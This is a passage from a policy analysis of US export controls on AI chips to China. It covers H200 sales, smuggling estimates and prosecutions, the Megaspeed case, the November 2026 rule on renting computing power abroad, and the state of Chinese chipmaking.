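Nvidia's own figures also suggest modest sales. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that it was no longer shipping them and had none in its forecast. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cautions that the figure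 covers the whole Hopper family. The sales figure is also hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would cost about $16 billion at that price. Some of those chips may have been sold in another quarter or not yet recorded as sales. Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped.

### Whether the sales created dependence

Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that the H200 policy did not appear to be altering China's drive for its own chips. They expected the imports to be a "temporary bridge", easing shortages while Chinese factories expanded. One month was too short to judge a policy meant to work over years, but the restrictions China kept for the rest of 2026 support their conclusion. It also closely fits the division of work that officials proposed in July, in which Nvidia would supply some chips for training, where Chinese ones were weakest, and Huawei and other domestic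 makers would keep the market for inference.

The dependence argument does not account for how easily China can protect Huawei's market on its own. Chinese import limits shelter Huawei from Nvidia just as American export controls do, so if the United States offered to sell chips, it would remove only its own part of that protection.

Huang was right about the companies, though. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and legal to export, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year on the unofficial market. Companies that pay such prices still prefer Nvidia, but their government decides how far they can act on that preference.

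Defenders of sales can reply that the policy came too late. China had already lost its American supply in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, so no sensible government would rely on it again, whereas uninterrupted sales might have kept China dependent. Nvidia's 95 per cent market share before the bans supports this reply. Greenbot reports that an executive at a Chinese technology company told the Financial Times in September 2025 that people had once hoped for renewed Nvidia supplies, but "now it's all hands on deck to build the domestic system."

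That remark is weaker evidence of lost trust than it seems. The executive spoke after Chinese regulators had ordered companies to cancel their purchases, and described people who had kept hoping for Nvidia chips through three years of American restrictions, so companies' trust had apparently survived the American bans. The bans may have destroyed officials' trust, but Feith argues that China's drive for self-reliance long predates them. He points out that China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He thinks relaxing the controls would subsidise the drive rather than stop it.

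Feith's examples show that China would probably have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard or spent as much. Chinese chipmakers prospered while the bans were in force, and Cambricon's revenue rose by 4,300 per cent in early 2025. The bans probably sped up a programme that already existed, and the sales that followed came too late and with too many conditions to slow it.

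Perhaps the chips on offer were not good enough. Jimmy Goodrich, who advises the think tank RAND, predicted in August 2025 that China would "miraculously" forget its security concerns if the United States approved a powerful Blackwell. The H200 partly tested this prediction. It is about six times as powerful as the H20, and China still held back most of the supply. China might have been more willing to accept a Blackwell. But a chip good enough to outweigh China's wish for independence would also do the most to help its developers catch up with American ones, which neither Sacks nor Trump would accept.

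Even successful sales might have given the United States less influence than Huang and Sacks hoped. A seller benefits from a buyer's dependence mainly because it can threaten to cut off supply, but each threat gives the buyer another reason to look elsewhere. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each layer of monitoring added to the licence conditions raises Chinese fears of espionage and can shorten the period in which American companies have any influence.

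### A safety limit with a price

The revenue share and the tariff are also hard to reconcile with defending the controls as a safety measure. At $27,000 each, the 146,000 H200s for a frontier run would cost about $3.9 billion, and a 25 per cent charge would bring the US government nearly $1 billion. The payment would not reduce any danger from a model trained on those chips. A government that took Moolenaar's comparison with uranium literally would not sell the chips at any tax rate.

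A charge can restrain harmful activity if it rises with the harm, as border charges on polluting steel do. But the charge on the H200 is the same whether the buyer trains a model to discover drugs or to find weaknesses in computer systems. It also probably didn't discourage many buyers, since they ordered far more chips than Nvidia had.

Other parts of the January rule look more like safety measures. The ban on military and weapons users and the checks on remote customers apply however much the exporter pays, and officials could keep them without the tariff. But the official reasons for the sales were mostly economic. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security,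 said in a press release from the bureau that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

In November 2026 Trump suggested to Fox News that he would also allow sales of Blackwells to China in "two years or three years", because newer chips would have replaced them by then. He described the chips already approved as "sort of semi-obsolete". But an H200 can do the same calculations in 2026 as it could when it was new. Its age matters mainly to a government that compares China's chips with America's, as it would in a race. Waiting could also have a safety benefit, because defenders with newer chips and better models may by then be able to cope with whatever the older chips can produce, but Trump did not give that reason.

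The controls have also become a bargaining tool. Sacks defended selling older chips partly as reciprocity. China had cut off rare earths, and he thought the United States would have to offer something as long as it needed Chinese goods. Before his November summit with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump put off tougher chip limits, explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there" (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade, and warns that policy changes make it hard for allies to plan.

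Chip limits that the United States is willing to bargain over could still serve safety if it asked for safeguards in return for chips. So far it has asked for money and trade concessions instead. Chinese officials therefore have reason to think that their control of rare earths will get them more chips than any safety commitment would.

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren want Congress, not the president, to make part of this decision. Their AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and it reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill in November. A president would find a ban set by Congress harder to trade away than a licensing rule, but he also could not offer to lift it in exchange for safeguards.

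## Smuggling, rented computing power and enforcement

Chinese developers have always used chips beyond those the US government allowed them to buy. Smugglers have brought banned chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented others in foreign data centres. Renting them this way appeared to be legal until November 2026.

Chinese buyers have also bought chips that Nvidia designed to stay just under the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. The H20 complied with the chip thresholds, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The H20 Problem* that exporting it broke separate restrictions on Chinese supercomputers. Such sales are easier to measure and stop than smuggling or rental because the seller is a known company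 with published products, and BIS can stop them by moving a threshold or writing to Nvidia.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who worked on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated the number of chips that smugglers took to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on their figure to cover 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, made its own estimate for both years in April 2026. Its comparison gives these central figures, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

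| Quantity smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Both later estimates use parts of the CNAS work, so the three estimates are not independent.

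Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggled computing power by first adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that figure for allegations that may be false and increased it for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

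Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled depends most on the share it assumes has been detected. It put that share between 10 and 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total would be a million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent.

The other approach starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI, following CNAS, multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added chips that bypass them. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or about 117,000 chips in all. Epoch AI's central assumption is that sellers handle 82 per cent of the trade, which would bring the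 total to about 143,000. For both years this approach gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, and a blend of the two approaches gave the final estimate of about 660,000.

Two allegations account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. One comes from the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other is based on a gap in the records of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company (about 111,000). Without Megaspeed, the total would fall by roughly two-fifths.

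According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but customs offices can also record the same shipment differently. The gap is therefore not proof of smuggling, though it makes the lowest estimates less plausible.

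The raw computing power of 660,000 H100-equivalents is enough for four frontier training runs of the size calculated earlier, but many of the chips probably can't be used that way. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a large training run needs many thousands connected in one place. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo as saying that smuggling on the scale of a data centre was extremely difficult and that Nvidia did not repair restricted products. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, however, and the biggest alleged schemes moved complete servers in bulk.

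### The prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The three were a co-founder, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. The charges against the other two remain allegations, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

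The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges, however, that most of the intermediary's orders ended up there.

The next largest case concerns Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. Police arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. Prosecutors say he named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports then needed no licence, and had the servers sent on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). The indictment cites an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone to China.

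Sellers sometimes stop a suspicious order themselves. A man who claimed to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 and paid more than $20 million towards them. The chip manufacturer could not verify that the servers had a real user in Thailand, and the sale fell through, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). The authorities charged him and two others in March 2026.

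Several cases are much smaller. Maruccia reports that prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company called Janford Realtor. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The Justice Department announced another investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump agreed to sell China the H200 (The Wire China, 2026, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*).

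These cases suggest that American authorities are better at piecing together smuggling afterwards than at preventing it. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began in October 2023. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The possible profits are also large compared with a sentence of a year and a day. One dealer on Epoch AI's list resold chips for $103 million, when the manufacturer's price was about $50 million.

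### Megaspeed

Megaspeed runs data centres in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 AI chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 or so are suspected of having gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or with other buyers. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

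The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and in November 2026 that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with American rules. Part of the confusion comes from its line of work, because serving Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia appeared to be legal, while shipping the chips to China was smuggling.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's list did not bind other suppliers, and Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which binds every American seller, only on 23 November 2026.

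The delay caused an open quarrel in the cabinet. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* calls this an unusually public rebuke. It also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales. If Bessent is right, a majority of the committee that controls the Entity List probably favored listing Megaspeed, so the delay presumably came before any vote.

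The Commerce and Justice Departments replied in a joint statement that Commerce had asked Nvidia for sales records, checked a site and interviewed people, and that Justice was now leading the investigation (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). Investigators may have reason not to alert a suspect by blacklisting it, but Megaspeed almost certainly knew it was under suspicion after its main supplier stopped selling to it.

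By then, the case had led Jensen Huang to resign temporarily as Nvidia's chief executive. He stepped down on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, which he admitted. They are not related. According to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, she took a controlling stake in the company in 2023 and left in August 2025. US intelligence agencies suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

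Nvidia's chairman said the company did not intend to reinstate Huang. Then Trump called in to a board meeting on the evening of Sunday 22 November, and the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC. CBS reports that he gave the directors "assurances" on national security. A few hours after Nvidia announced Huang's return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

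The listing requires only reasonable cause, not proof of a crime. Investigators are still examining whether Megaspeed shipped chips to China as part of a criminal investigation, and Huang's affair does not help to settle the question. But the US government was slow to act. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government required other American companies to get a licence to do so, and the government acted only after a scandal had made Megaspeed famous.

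### Why renting escaped the earlier rules

BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Its 2023 revision of the controls did require a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review (2026) explains, the revision did not specify whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company owned and a Chinese company only rented time on.

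Officials took some steps short of a ban. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over cloud access, but it has not become law.

The Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Singapore and Malaysia on Nvidia chips owned by other companies. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice", according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for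 five to seven years. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that H200 licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer, while rental had no such cap and included the newer Blackwell chips.

IFP estimated that China would have computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s in 2026, with about 1 million of that (22 per cent) rented abroad. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million (32 per cent) rented abroad. ServerNews, the source of these figures, also reports that IFP urged American policymakers to restrict rental, so the 2027 forecast describes what would happen without such a restriction.

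Rental is even harder to estimate than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names the two as the main reasons nobody can give a precise total for Chinese compute. In April 2026, it put the rented share at more than a third. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. The new estimate is close to IFP's, but such a large revision in seven months is a reason to treat both as rough.

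The rented share is larger for frontier training, because rented chips tend to be newer and in bigger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rental provides about a third of the computing power China can use for the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. A government that wants to police rental can start with a few very large sites, whereas smuggled chips may be anywhere in China.

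### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that serves certain customers on a large scale. Those customers are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP for all of them together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

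12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/193 of the frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s would also exceed the limit. BIS has therefore set the limit low enough to cover both training and large services that only run finished models.

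An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including through digital links. The rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so it applies whether the customer or the operator runs the training.

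Enforcement depends heavily on companies checking each other. A chip seller has to obtain a data centre's records on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. The seller must also warn buyers that they will need a licence if they later serve Chinese companies above the limit.

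Operators already renting computing power to Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence, or would "face future export restrictions". Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS decides case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for the decision. It adds that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, although its processing times have already risen steeply. If BIS cannot answer by February, Chinese customers could lose access because of the delay, without BIS having refused a licence.

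The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. This is one of the few places where the chip controls treat a low-risk use differently, even when the customer is Chinese. Compliance will be hard to verify, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption would be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform and that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

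The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Chinese companies can still rent computing power in them, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, a measure aimed more at smuggling than at rental.

#### Whether BIS had the authority

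WilmerHale doubts that BIS had the legal power to impose the whole rule. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on renting computing power, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

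BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating sellers than data centres. Sending a chip abroad is an export, and BIS has long restricted exports for particular uses. But an operator that already owns its chips ships nothing when it rents computing power to a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", one of the acts that the Export Control Reform Act covers. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the licences for current operators would lift.

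BIS also says that the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies which broke the rule should report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along, and Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". The claims are hard to reconcile with officials' years of attempts to close the gap through new rules and legislation.

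The rule could affect operators even if a court later rejected parts of it. A data centre needs new chips every few years to keep its customers, and BIS can refuse licences for those chips without regulating the rental of computing power.

Political support for enforcing the rule is less certain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Commerce still has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that it will, now that Trump has pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang.

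### What a leaky limit achieves

Export controls can raise costs even when they are often evaded. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One case on its list, 10,000 H100s for $250 million, implies a normal price of $25,000 each. On that basis, the 146,000 chips for a frontier training run would cost about $3.7 billion from Nvidia and $5.5 billion to $7.3 billion from smugglers. The smugglers' price might deter a small company, but ByteDance or Alibaba could pay it. Renting involved no smuggler's premium, which helps explain why it grew so large.

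Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that China gets about a fifth of its computing power from smuggled chips, in addition to the nearly one quarter that it rents. If that is right, China got more than two-fifths of its computing power by routes that the United States had banned or has since restricted. A fifth of IFP's total would be around 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is above Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range.

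Chinese companies still wanted far more computing power than they got, which suggests that the controls had some effect. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a congressional disclosure that ChinaTalk describes, and BIS returned the applications without approving them. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those applications alone covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Companies may ask for more than they expect to receive, but demand clearly far exceeded supply.

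CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. How much they slow China depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the new rule stops delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore add five to six months to the US lead in computing power. The lead in model capabilities would probably grow by less, since Chinese developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

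If the aim is to restrain AI development, smuggled chips are harder to control than rented ones, because they run for unidentified owners in places that no American or allied official can inspect. Rented chips stay in known buildings, and the operator can end the contract. Blocking rentals while smuggling continues may push some Chinese training from supervised buildings into hidden ones. BIS could still make safety testing by Chinese customers a condition of the licences that operators need by February 2027.

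## How much the controls limit Chinese developers

If the controls hold back Chinese AI, it is because Chinese companies get fewer good chips, have less computing power as a result, and so train weaker models or train them later. Analysts can count most legal chip sales and test any released model. But they have to estimate total computing power, and nobody can observe the models that Chinese developers would have built without the controls.

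### China's computing power

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips available to Chinese companies from every source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
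| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About two-thirds of the total computing power came from foreign chips, most of them American designs. Nvidia's H20 made up almost half of the legal imports. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (70,500 H100-equivalents) and Cambricon (44,000).

In a companion estimate, another ChinaTalk writer calculated how many chips Chinese developers would need for the work they do, training models and serving users, and also got 2.8 million. The two writers compared their work only after they had finished, but the margins of error are so wide that the agreement may be partly luck.

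The Institute for Progress (IFP) used a different method for its later total of 4.6 million, so the increase since April does not measure growth. IFP expects about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, ServerNews reports. ChinaTalk's November model implies a higher total of about 6 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that rental is a fifth of China's supply, and that the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training are nearly all the rented ones.

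Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they count. Epoch AI finds from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's count by owner, which leaves out smuggled chips, shows Chinese companies with just over 5 per cent of the leading chips at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million would be a larger share, 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, because it includes both smuggled and rented chips.

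China's AI computing capacity can grow quickly while its share of the world total falls. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect Chinese capacity to grow by 88 per cent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. World capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If both rates held for a year, a Chinese share of 10 per cent would fall to about 7 per cent.

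China's computing power is also spread among many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than half of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese developers a few months later. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic performance. They overstate the practical performance of Huawei's chips, whose software leaves more of that peak unused. They also undercount the H20, whose fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at running trained models, according to ChinaTalk. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

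### Three bottlenecks in Chinese chipmaking

#### Lithography

The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML does not ship them to China. SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's processors, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which cannot print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore prints each layer in several passes that have to line up. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

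SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, since Chinese substitutes for the best chipmaking machines probably won't arrive before then. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a chip made with N+3 and found that SMIC had matched the density of an older TSMC process, N6, but with more complexity, lower efficiency and weaker control of the process.

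#### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large chip is likelier to catch one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. CNAS put SMIC's yield for 7-nanometre chips at 26 per cent in September 2026, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Suppose that figure applies to a piece of silicon of 665 square millimetres, the size of the two in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. Then D is about 0.2, and a piece of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 45 per cent. A small phone chip of 100 square millimetres would reach 82 per cent.

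Huawei did shrink the silicon in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. The same arithmetic helps explain why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 good enough for Huawei's phones but not viable for data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, however, Huawei makes the Ascend 950 with N+3. Huawei may be able to tolerate a yield that would ruin a commercial foundry, because its customers cannot buy from Nvidia and its government wants the chips.

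SMIC seems to have enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips despite its low yield. About 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer. Even at a yield of 26 per cent, 37 of them would work, and 1.5 million Ascend chips with two pieces each would take about 81,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 7,000 a month. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China's advanced output was much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026)). Even output near the lower figure would cover Huawei's AI chips, though phones and other chip designers need wafers too. The research firm TrendForce (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's capacity could keep Cambricon from tripling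 its output in 2026 as planned. A second foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun making 7-nanometre chips with Huawei's involvement (heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

#### Memory

Huawei's most severe shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding its HBM production from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a forecast 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began to ship in 2022, is usable.

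Huawei has designed around the shortage. Running a language model has two stages. The chip first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of traffic to and from memory. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950, the PR, for the first stage and gives it slower and more plentiful memory. It keeps the scarce fast memory for the other version, the DT. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 follows from where the memory comes from:

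| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on memory that Huawei could not legally buy today, most of which comes from its existing stock.

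More Chinese memory will not by itself close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, counting only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory factor should fall to 11, but the other factor should rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, leaving a gap of about 100 times. By then the processor, and so lithography, will hold Huawei back almost as much as memory does.

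### What Huawei and its rivals produce

Counting all its sources of memory, Huawei should make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would probably be less than 4 per cent of that, and at most 6 per cent.

Other estimates are similar or lower. Even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that it would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. IFP expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million it expects from the United States. Feith cites these figures in testimony published by the Hudson Institute. The Council's paper and IFP both argue for strict controls, and low estimates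 of Huawei's output support their case, but Epoch AI's more detailed model reaches a similar conclusion.

Market share figures look much better for Huawei, but they conflict. Nvidia still supplied 34 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28 per cent, according to IDC data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Bernstein gives Nvidia 8 per cent and Huawei about half, according to 莊's *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to take nearly 90 per cent of 2026 sales, up from 45 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Eight months earlier, TrendForce had forecast about half.

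The estimates differ partly because IDC counts chips and Bernstein counts money. In IDC's figures a weak Nvidia card counts as much as a strong one, and IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it included. Either way, market share is a poor measure of how well China is supplied. If Nvidia sold nothing, Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have the whole market however few chips they made.

By IDC's count, Huawei shipped 572,000 chips from January to June. It would have to ship over 900,000 in the second half of the year to reach the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's forecast.

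### Chip controls and equipment controls

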